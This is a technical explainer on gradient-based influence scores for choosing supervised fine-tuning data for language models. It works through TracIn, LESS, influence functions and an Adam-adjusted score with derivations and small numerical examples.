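# Gradient-based influence scores for individual training examples in supervised fine-tuning of language models

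## What a score for a training example is meant to measure

Developers adapt a pre-trained language model to a task by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They usually have more examples than the task needs, and many have little to do with it. Gradient-based influence scores are one way to sort these examples. Each score estimates how much training on an example would help the model on a chosen task. Computing the scores requires comparing gradients, but not a separate training run for each example.

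*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) is a typical case. It starts with a pool of 270,679 instruction examples, each a written request paired with a response, and every example in the pool is a candidate for training. FLAN V2, a compilation of older language-processing datasets, supplied 100,000 of them, and a collection of problems with the reasoning written out supplied another 100,000. The rest are open-ended requests with human-written answers, 55,668 from Open Assistant and 15,011 from Dolly. The target is one benchmark at a time, and a few worked examples of the target task form the validation set. TyDiQA, which tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage across nine languages, has nine validation examples, one per language. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, has 69, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has 285. The problem is to choose which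 candidates to train on within a budget, the share of the pool that may go into training. Here the budget is 5%, or 13,533 examples.

Both alternatives to selecting examples from the pool have drawbacks. Training on the whole pool takes more compute, and a broad mixture can limit how well the model learns a particular skill. Xia and colleagues found that training on the validation examples alone rarely improved the model. They used Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B, open models from 2023. Most evidence on these scores comes from open models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

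### What one training step does

*Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs for a target task. When the inputs are natural-language instructions, this is usually called instruction tuning. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the response, it assigns a probability to the token that comes next, given the instruction and the response so far. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss of the whole example is the average over the response tokens, excluding the instruction tokens. A two-token response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.40.

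The gradient of that loss is a list with one number for each trainable parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction lowers the loss, and plain gradient descent does only this. Its usual form is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step uses a small random group of examples called a batch:

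$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move. Xia and colleagues trained for four epochs (passes through the training set) with batches of 128 examples and a peak learning rate of 0.00002. With 13,533 examples, that comes to 106 steps per epoch and 424 in total. The full pool would take about 8,460 steps.

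Each example has its own term in the sum, which makes it possible to score examples individually. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that the gradient over the response tokens is the update the example would contribute during instruction tuning. If that update also points in a direction that lowers the loss on the validation set, the example is useful to the target task at that point in training.

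Real fine-tuning runs usually use the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to adjust each parameter's update separately. They can also use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. For Llama-2-7B, this means 135 million trainable parameters, just under 2% of the model's size.

### Three questions about the same example

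"How much does this example help?" has at least three precise readings, and the literature often slides between them.

On one reading, the score measures how far the validation loss falls after a single update to the current model on the example. This report calls that the next-step effect. It is defined for any candidate example, including one that no training run has used, and it changes as the model changes.

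A score can also be meant to estimate the effect of removing an example from one step of a finished run, given a record of the run's initial parameters and exact sequence of batches. Measuring this effect directly requires repeating that step without the example, then replaying every later step with the same data. The single-step removal effect is the final validation loss of the replay minus that of the original run, so a positive value means that the example helped. Two identical examples can have different effects if the run used them at different steps. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) call this effect trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it as the ground truth for evaluating estimates in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*

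The oldest interpretation of a training example's score is based on leave-one-out retraining. The score is meant to measure the retraining effect, which is the difference in validation loss between a model trained on the full training set and a new model trained without that example.

A model with one parameter is enough to show how much the answers can differ. The parameter θ starts at 0, the validation loss is ½(θ − 1)², and the training set consists of two identical examples with that same loss. Training uses SGD with a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per step. The first step moves θ to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75.

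- At the start, one step on either copy cuts the validation loss from 0.5 to 0.125, so the next-step effect is 0.375.
- If the first copy drops out of its step and the rest of the run repeats, θ ends at 0.5 and the final loss is 0.125 where it had been 0.031. The single-step removal effect is 0.094.
- If one copy disappears from the training set and the model then trains until the loss stops falling, θ reaches 1, exactly as it would with both copies. The retraining effect is zero.

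All three numbers are correct. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) counted the zero as a weakness of scoring an example by retraining without it, because deleting one of several near-copies is likely to change nothing even when the copies together matter a lot.

Another problem with the retraining effect is that it has no single value. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can produce different models, because the initial parameters and the composition of the batches vary at random. One example among thousands may well change the result less than reshuffling the data does. A replay for the single-step removal effect holds this randomness fixed, but its answer applies only to one particular run.

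The rest of this report covers first-order scores, which estimate the next-step effect. They use only gradients and ignore curvature, which is how the gradients change as the parameters move. TracIn, the 2020 method of Garima and colleagues, and LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, compute this estimate at several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) and add up the results. Garima and colleagues interpret the sum as the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each of those checkpoints, and they note that this interpretation also covers examples outside the training set. Data selection depends on this coverage because LESS takes its checkpoints from a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool, so the other 95% of the candidates were never in that run and can't be removed from it. Xia and colleagues state that the underlying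 formula supports counterfactual reasoning over "one optimization step at a time, not the entire training procedure". Their introduction for general readers, Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, also reduces the question of how a candidate affects performance to the effect of one training step.

Other papers are less careful about the target. *f-INE* (2025) lists TracIn and LESS among efficient ways to estimate leave-one-out retraining. Researchers may reasonably use the scores to approximate retraining effects, but a poor match with retraining would not show that the scores are wrong about the next step. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws a general lesson from recent work that one should separate the target from the approximation used to estimate it. Garima and colleagues provide some direct evidence about the next step. They compared the first-order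 prediction for a training step with the actual change in test loss in a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.978. However, the network was very small, and the test covered whole batches rather than individual examples.

Someone selecting data wants the set of 13,533 examples that leaves the model best at the target task after a complete run. None of the three effects identifies that set. The next-step effect leaves out how later steps change an example's contribution, and any overlap between that example and the others in the set. It is appealing mostly because it takes little compute.

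### The cost of measuring effects directly

Measuring the retraining effect of every example in the pool would require one run on the full pool and 270,679 more, each leaving out a different example. Even if each run took only one hour on one GPU, the total would be almost 31 years of GPU time. By comparison, Xia and colleagues computed the gradients of every candidate example for LESS in 48 hours on a single A100.

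Counting gradients leads to the same conclusion without guessing the speed. Four epochs over the pool require about 1.08 million example gradients, and repeating the run once per example takes about 293 billion. Scoring every candidate at four checkpoints also takes about 1.08 million, plus comparatively few for the warm-up run and the validation set. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) still describes one retraining per training point as infeasible at the scale of large language models.

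Measuring single-step removal effects takes no less compute. In a four-epoch run each example appears in four steps, so a full set of measurements needs 1.08 million replays. The average replay covers half the run, so the total equals about 540,000 complete runs. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) considered exact computation of a closely related quantity demanding even for about 100 examples, and they used 200 in their own check against true values. Trying every possible training set of 13,533 examples is impossible, because the number of ways to pick them from this pool has more than 23,000 digits.

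### From influence functions to LESS

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used influence functions from robust statistics to trace a model's prediction to the training examples responsible for it. Influence functions combine gradients with curvature to estimate the retraining effect from the finished model, without retraining it. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one with a single lowest point. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the actual changes. Neural networks violate the assumptions, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates matched retraining poorly for these models. The estimates did closely match a different quantity, which is roughly the effect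 of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to its current ones.

Hara and colleagues defined influence through the training run, without assuming that training had reached a minimum. Their counterfactual run starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but omits one example from every step that would have used it. In a one-epoch run, that is a single step. Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both trace the single-step removal effect to Hara and colleagues' paper. Hara and colleagues called their quantity SGD-influence and estimated it by working backwards through the stored parameters of each step. Their purpose was data cleansing, which means finding harmful training examples so they can be deleted.

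TracIn follows a single training run, without changing the training set, and scores each example by how much the test loss falls at the steps that used it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts this with the earlier methods it covers, which all define influence through changes to the training set. Garima and colleagues (later papers cite the first author as Pruthi) tested TracIn on mislabelled data. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the wrong class that a trained model rated most likely. After training on the altered data, they ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image is an outlier and does a lot to reduce its own loss, so a high score suggested a wrong label. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the altered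 images, while influence functions and a third method, representer points, found less than half in the same share of their rankings.

Researchers later used influence scores to select fine-tuning data, treating a high score as a reason to include an example. Xia and colleagues scored each candidate example against the validation set and kept the top 5%. To make the TracIn formula work for instruction tuning, they adapted it to Adam and corrected for response length. They also shortened the gradient vectors, first with LoRA and then by random projection, which multiplies each vector by a random matrix while roughly preserving inner products. They name a 2023 paper by Han and colleagues as their closest forerunner. That paper used model gradients to choose pretraining data that would improve learning from examples in the prompt.

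*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) still uses the recipe. It begins with a LoRA warm-up run on random examples, saves a checkpoint and the Adam state after every epoch, projects the gradients and computes first-order scores. Unlike LESS, which reduces the scores to one number per training example, it keeps a separate score for each pairing of a training example with a target example.

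## The first-order estimate of one example's effect

The next-step effect of one candidate is easy to measure by updating the model on it and computing the change in validation loss, but doing this for a large pool is difficult. For the 270,679 candidates that Xia and colleagues used and the 285 validation examples of MMLU, it would take a separate update for each candidate and about 77 million loss evaluations at every checkpoint. The first-order estimate needs only one gradient for each candidate, one averaged gradient for the validation set, and the inner product of each candidate's gradient with the validation gradient.

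### From a training step to an inner product

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss on the validation set and $\theta_t$ the current parameters. If training moves the parameters by an amount $\Delta$, the Taylor expansion of the loss around $\theta_t$ is

$$L(\theta_t+\Delta) = L(\theta_t) + \nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta + \dots$$

The dot in the second term stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. This term is what the change in loss would be if the slope at $\theta_t$ stayed the same throughout the move. The slope usually changes, and the third term accounts for that through the Hessian $H$, a square table of second derivatives. Later terms involve higher derivatives and shrink even faster as the move gets smaller.

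A first-order estimate keeps the slope term and discards everything after it:

$$L(\theta_t+\Delta) - L(\theta_t) \approx \nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\Delta$$

So far the optimizer has played no part. It matters only because it determines $\Delta$. When SGD takes a step on a single candidate $z$, the move is $\Delta = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$, and substituting this gives

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

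The validation loss therefore falls by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. This estimated decrease is the candidate's score, and a positive score means the example should help. All candidates share the same learning rate at a given checkpoint, so the inner product alone is enough to rank them.

The derivation doesn't require the candidate to resemble the validation examples, so Xia and colleagues consider the method suitable for a pool with little text from the target task. For a Bengali question about a passage, their method selected an English example of the same kind of task, while word matching selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks.

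The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A candidate can therefore get a high score because its gradient points in a useful direction or just because its gradient is long. Garima and colleagues saw this when they scored training examples for a model that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 classes. Articles that the model misclassified had high losses and long gradients, and they appeared as strong influences, good or bad, on many different test articles. The researchers filtered them out to make the results clearer.

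### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of its validation loss is (2, 1). Candidate A has gradient (1, 0.5) and candidate B has gradient (−1, 1). The learning rate is 0.1.

A step on A moves the parameters by (−0.1, −0.05), so the predicted change in validation loss is 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.25. A step on B moves them by (0.1, −0.1), so the predicted change is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.1) = +0.1. B's change to the second parameter lowers the predicted loss, but its change to the first raises it by twice as much, because the loss is twice as steep in that parameter.

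The true changes also depend on the curvature of the validation loss. Suppose the Hessian of this loss is diag(4, 1), so the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, with no interaction between them. Suppose also that all higher derivatives are zero. For A, the second-order term is ½ × (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.05²), or about 0.021, so the loss actually falls by 0.229. The table adds a third candidate, C.

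| Candidate | Gradient | Inner product with (2, 1) | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.250 | −0.229 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | +0.100 | +0.125 |
| C | (1.3, 0) | 2.6 | −0.260 | −0.226 |

The estimate is too optimistic for all three candidates because this loss curves upwards in every direction. It also ranks C above A, although A helps slightly more, because all of C's step is along the first parameter, where the slope flattens fastest. Errors like this can reorder candidates with similar scores, but the scores of A and B are too far apart for their order to change.

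The discarded second-order term includes the parameter change as a factor twice, so it grows with the square of the step. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the first-order term ten times smaller and the second-order term a hundred times smaller. At a rate of 0.01, the predicted change for A is −0.025 and the true change is −0.0248. At a rate of 1, the predicted fall is 2.5, but the loss falls by only 0.375. At 1.2, the inner product has the same positive value, but the loss rises because the step goes so far past the minimum that it ends at a higher loss than where it started.

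The estimate therefore becomes less accurate as the step gets larger. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion to choose fine-tuning data, and explicitly limits the length of the update so that the approximation holds. Fine-tuning runs use very low learning rates, such as the 0.00002 used by Xia and colleagues, but a low rate does not guarantee a small error, because the error also depends on the curvature and on the length of the candidate's gradient.

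### Dividing a step among the members of a batch

Real training steps use many examples at once. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey, describes single-example steps as unrealistic in practice, since training would be far too slow. With a batch $B_t$, SGD moves the parameters along the average of the members' gradients, and the estimate becomes

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx -\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t} \nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

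Garima and colleagues define each batch member's share as its own term in this sum. If A and B form a batch, their average gradient is (0, 0.75), the step is (0, −0.075), and the predicted change is −0.075. A's share is −0.125 and B's is +0.05, half of what each would get alone. In a batch of 128, every share would be 1/128 of the single-example value. Dividing all scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so Xia and colleagues score each candidate as if it were alone in its batch.

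The argument assumes that the loss changes linearly over the step, so that the examples' contributions add up to the total change. But with the curvature from the table, half a step on A alone changes the loss by −0.120 and half a step on B alone by +0.056, for a sum of −0.063, while taking both together changes it by −0.072. The difference of about 0.009 can't be attributed to either example alone. It arises because the two moves cancel along the first parameter, where curvature is high, and it would change if A were paired with a different example. Garima and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to divide the actual loss change among the examples in a batch, and they define shares only for the first-order version. Xia and colleagues state that interactions within the batch must be negligible for the approximation to be accurate. The same problem arises on a larger scale when one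 selects thousands of examples together.

### TracIn's sum over a training run

A model passes through many parameter values during training, and an example that helps at one of them may be useless at another. Garima and colleagues built TracIn to cover the whole run. They began with an idealized version for single-example steps, in which the influence of $z$ is the total fall in test loss over all the steps that used $z$:

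$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \big[L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

Each training step uses exactly one example, so the influences of all training examples add up to the total fall in loss over training. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the loss fell from 0.5 to 0.125 to 0.031, so the first copy of the example has an influence of 0.375 and the second 0.094, for a total of 0.469.

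Replacing each difference with its first-order estimate gives TracIn itself. In the one-parameter model, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.125. Their sum, 0.625, is more than the entire initial loss, as expected at a learning rate as high as 0.5. With small steps, the sum stays close to the total of the actual differences.

TracIn in this form still requires the parameters at every step. Garima and colleagues therefore used a version that needs only $k$ checkpoints, with parameters $\theta_{1},\dots,\theta_{k}$:

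$$\text{TracInCP}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(\theta_{i})\cdot\nabla \ell(z;\theta_{i})$$

The weight $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before checkpoint $i$. The formula assumes that this rate is constant within each stretch and that the model trains on every example once between checkpoints. It treats each of these training steps as if it happened at the next checkpoint.

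The learning rate usually falls steadily during training, so Xia and colleagues use its average over each epoch. Otherwise an example could score higher just because it came early in an epoch. If the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero over four epochs, the averages are 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8 of the peak, so the first checkpoint counts seven times as much as the last.

### What a few checkpoints leave out

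LESS represents the 424 steps of its warm-up run by four checkpoints, so it uses the gradients at the end of each epoch in place of those at about a hundred separate steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, names this reliance on selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy.

Garima and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using checkpoints, comparing the checkpoint scores with TracIn scores from every training step on a small digit classifier. Adding checkpoints improved the correlation, and it improved more when they chose checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly than when they spaced them evenly. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the final one did. They warn that scores from the finished model alone can be noisy, because once the loss has flattened,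 gradients are tiny and add little to the sum. They also advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates.

The highest-ranked examples can also differ between checkpoints. On the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, the top of the ranking contained relatively many deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and relatively many trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned to recognize different classes at different times.

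Xia and colleagues provide indirect evidence from instruction tuning. They selected data for Llama-2-7B using either one checkpoint or four. Averaged over their three benchmarks, random selection scored 46.0, selection with one checkpoint 47.8, and selection with four 49.3. They suspect that gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning, which would make a single checkpoint unrepresentative.

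Using only a few checkpoints also has an advantage. The exact version of TracIn depends on the order in which a particular run visited its examples, which would differ in another run. Garima and colleagues note that the checkpoint version ignores this order, and they consider it an improvement on the exact version in that respect.

### The original test of TracIn

The CIFAR-10 experiment described in the previous section was the main evidence for TracIn in 2020. The model was ResNet-56, an image classifier that reached 93.4% test accuracy with correct labels and 87.0% with the altered labels. The TracIn scores used a checkpoint from every 30 epochs of a 270-epoch run and gradients for the last layer only. For the same share of data checked, correcting the wrong labels that TracIn found raised test accuracy more than correcting those that influence functions or representer points found.

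The learning rate in that run dropped by a factor of ten three times, so the weights in the TracInCP formula differed greatly between early and late checkpoints. Weighting all checkpoints equally still gave similar results, which the researchers took as support for leaving the learning rate out of implementations.

The experiment tested only part of the formula. It ranked images by their influence on their own loss, for which the inner product is the squared length of the image's gradient. The ranking therefore depended only on the lengths of the gradients, not on the angle between two different gradients, which matters heavily when selecting data for a target task. The experiment showed that long gradients are a good sign of a wrong label, but it did not test whether TracIn correctly identifies which training examples help the model with other examples.

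### Scores that depend on the data they select

TracIn was designed to explain a completed training run. Data selection requires the scores before the final run begins, but the checkpoints in the formula would come from that run. Xia and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because the scores determine the training set, which determines the checkpoints, which in turn determine the scores.

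In the two-parameter example, whether B should be in the training set depends on which examples are already in it. Suppose that A's gradient stays at (1, 0.5) and training takes three steps on A. Because of the curvature, the validation gradient shrinks from (2, 1) to (0.8, 0.85). B's inner product with it rises from −1 to +0.05, so B goes from harmful to very slightly helpful. If training had instead taken one step on B, the validation gradient would have become (2.4, 0.9), and B's inner product with it would have dropped to −1.5.

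LESS avoids the circularity by taking checkpoints from a warm-up run on random candidates, which is similar to the final run but not the same. Jung and colleagues take all gradients from the model before fine-tuning and represent training on the selected set as one averaged step from that starting point. This makes the problem well defined, but it treats the gradients as fixed throughout fine-tuning.

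### Influence functions

Influence functions, the older method of Koh and Liang, use the slope of the validation loss in the same way as TracIn but combine it with a different move $\Delta$. In TracIn, $\Delta$ is the move the optimizer makes in one step, while in influence functions it is the difference between the parameters of two fully trained models.

The derivation starts from parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ training examples. One then gives example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and lets training settle at a new minimum. At the old minimum the average training gradient is zero, so the extra weight leaves an unbalanced gradient of $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$. The parameters move until the rising slope of the training loss cancels it. If $H$ is now the Hessian of the training loss, that happens when $H\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$.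 Solving for $\Delta$ and inserting it into the slope term gives

$$L(\theta^*+\Delta) - L(\theta^*) \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla L(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ corresponds to removing the example and gives an estimate of the effect of retraining without it. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign in their definition of influence, so a negative value means the example is helpful, which is the opposite of TracIn's convention.

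The derivation uses both assumptions from the previous section. Convergence makes the average gradient zero to begin with, and strict convexity gives $H$ an inverse when the loss is twice-differentiable. Large networks generally meet neither condition. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that such networks often have many equally good minima, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse, and that developers usually stop training early to save compute and avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions.

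The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the inverse exists. Koh and Liang tried this on a small image network that had 2,616 parameters and had not converged. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, each time continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. Grosse and colleagues go further and replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has downward curvature.

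The other obstacle is the memory and computation that the Hessian requires. It has one entry for each pair of parameters. Even for the 135 million LoRA parameters that Xia and colleagues trained in Llama-2-7B, storing it at four bytes per entry would take about 73 petabytes, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the parameter count. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the validation gradient, which they could reuse for every training example. Grosse and colleagues note that this approximation still often takes thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

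Researchers have developed several cheaper approximations:

- DataInf, from Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, where the exact method would average first and then invert.
- EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.
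- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), replaces the network with a simpler model that takes randomly projected gradients as its inputs, and for which a good formula for leaving out one example already exists.

TRAK usually averages over a handful of trained models. Park and colleagues tested how well the methods predict a model's outputs after retraining on random subsets of the training data, and TRAK did significantly better than TracIn at a similar speed. Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf and the plain inner product with the exact damped influence function on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for the exact calculation. DataInf correlated more strongly with the exact values at each of three LoRA sizes. These comparisons are a good reason to prefer methods like TRAK and DataInf for questions about retraining, but they don't test the next-step effect, which is all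 the plain inner product estimates.

### How the two estimates can disagree

The inverse Hessian can change the sign of an example's estimated effect. Suppose A and B from the two-parameter model belong to a large training set, and training has converged to a minimum of a training loss whose Hessian is also diag(4, 1). Multiplying a training gradient by the inverse Hessian divides its first entry by 4 and leaves its second entry unchanged. For A, the product of the validation gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient is 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. For B, it is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Both values are positive, so extra weight on B lowers the validation loss after retraining, even though a single step on B raises it.

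The other training examples cause this reversal. B moves the first parameter in a harmful direction, but the training loss curves steeply along that parameter, so later steps push it back. The curvature is weaker along the second parameter, so much more of B's helpful movement remains. If B gets slightly more weight at every step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the validation loss is higher than it would otherwise be for the first six steps and lower from the seventh onwards. TracIn's formula describes the first step, while the influence function describes the state at convergence.

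Koh and Liang found the same kind of disagreement in real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful and every image with the other label looked harmful. This was an artefact of pixel values never being negative, which makes the inner product of any two images non-negative. With the inverse Hessian, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful.

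This is a reason to interpret the sign of a first-order score cautiously. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) built a set of tutoring dialogues for ten African languages and used TracIn-style influence scores to check the dialogues' quality with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. All the dialogues had positive scores, and the researchers concluded that each one contributes positively to the model's performance. The scores don't establish this, because dialogues generated from common templates may well share a large gradient component, which could make all the inner products positive whatever else the dialogues contain. A positive score also does not mean that removing the example would hurt performance, as the two identical examples in the one-parameter model show.

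The influence function is more closely linked to retraining than first-order scores are, but it needs a model that has already finished training, which is awkward for selecting fine-tuning data. *In2Core* (2024) uses DataInf to select instruction data, after first fine-tuning a reference model on the full pool. This saves compute only if developers can reuse the reference model or its scores, for example to choose data for a larger model, as the paper proposes. The paper's results are also unclear. According to the text, training on the best half of 50,000 dialogues gave a lower validation loss than training on the full set, but according to a figure caption, the full set did better in all cases. First-order scores need no second derivatives and can use checkpoints from any stage of training, including a short run on a small part of the pool.

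## Accounting for the Adam optimizer

The inner product of two gradients predicts the effect of an SGD step, but developers rarely fine-tune language models with SGD. When Xia and colleagues trained on a random quarter of their pool, the average score on the three benchmarks was 46.9 with Adam and 44.0 with SGD. Two-thirds of the difference came from TyDiQA.

To score candidates for an Adam run, one replaces the SGD move $\Delta$ in the Taylor expansion with the move that Adam would make.

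### How Adam turns a gradient into a step

Of Adam's two running averages, the first moment $m$ tracks past gradients and the second moment $v$ tracks their squares. When a batch produces the gradient $g_t$, Adam updates both:

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

These operations treat each parameter separately. *GIST* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.9 and 0.999 as the typical values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. With those values, a new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first average, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in the second.

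Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in a run. Adam corrects this bias by dividing each by the total weight it has given to real gradients so far:

$$\hat m_{t+1} = \frac{m_{t+1}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}, \qquad \hat v_{t+1} = \frac{v_{t+1}}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}$$

It then changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}$$

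where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Dividing by the root of the second moment makes step sizes more similar across parameters. If one parameter usually has gradients around 0.01 and another around 1, Adam moves them by similar amounts, whereas SGD would move the second a hundred times as far. The effect is most extreme on the first step, when $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square, so every parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate and the gradient affects only the direction.

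### The Adam score

Xia and colleagues compute the move that Adam would make if its next batch contained only the candidate $z$. They take $m$ and $v$ from a checkpoint, put $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ in place of $g_t$, and call the resulting ratio of corrected moments $\Gamma(z,\theta)$. The predicted change in validation loss is then

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\Gamma(z,\theta_t)$$

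The full LESS score adds this up over $k$ checkpoints, weighting each by the average learning rate $\bar\eta_i$ of its epoch:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

The cosine takes the place of the inner product to correct for response length, which the next section covers.

The validation gradient stays raw because Adam never takes a step on the validation examples. This gradient measures the slope of the validation loss in each direction, which does not depend on the optimizer. The candidate's gradient matters only through the training step it causes, and Adam changes that step.

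In the two-parameter example, the validation gradient was (2, 1). Suppose the square roots of the second moments are 1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, and stay fixed during scoring. If we ignore momentum for now, Adam divides each candidate's gradient by these roots.

| Candidate | Raw gradient | Rescaled gradient | Inner product, raw | Inner product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
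| A | (1, 0.5) | (1, 5) | 2.5 | 7 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 10) | −1.0 | 8 |
| C | (1.3, 0) | (1.3, 0) | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The ranking reverses. C had the highest raw score and now has the lowest, while B goes from harmful to most helpful. Adam makes B's helpful update to the second parameter ten times as large, because gradients for that parameter have usually been small, and this outweighs the harmful update to the first. Rescaling the validation gradient too would give inner products of 52 for A and 98 for B, which don't correspond to the predicted effect of any Adam step.

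Rescaling also changes how far the parameters move, so the curvature term may matter more than it did under SGD. With the earlier Hessian, diag(4, 1), a rescaled step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.069 for A and 0.075 for B, in line with the scores. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.555 and B by only 0.28, because B's large move along the second parameter reaches the minimum in that direction and so lowers the loss by only half as much as a constant slope would. The scores rank A and B correctly only at learning rates below about 0.027.

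### Where the score departs from a real Adam step

Even for a single step, $\Gamma$ only approximates what Adam would do with the candidate in a real fine-tuning run, partly because the Adam state comes from a different run. Training on the selected examples would produce different averages from those of the warm-up run on random candidates. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this worsens the circularity of data selection, since the score now depends on earlier gradients as well as on the current parameters.

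The scales also differ, because the warm-up run built its averages from batches of 128 examples and the score inserts the gradient of one example into them. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that, for a given parameter, the gradients of individual examples vary independently around an average close to zero. Averaging 128 of them makes the typical squared gradient 128 times smaller, so a typical candidate's squared gradient is 128 times the stored second moment. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and after a long warm-up run, inserting the candidate would raise the second moment by about 13% and its square root by about 6%.

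LESS uses a short warm-up run, and Adam has taken only 106 steps by the end of the first epoch. At that point, a new squared gradient gets about 1% of the weight in the bias-corrected second moment. Under the same assumptions, inserting a typical candidate more than doubles the second moment, which makes the denominator 50% larger. After the fourth epoch, the candidate still increases the denominator by about 17%.

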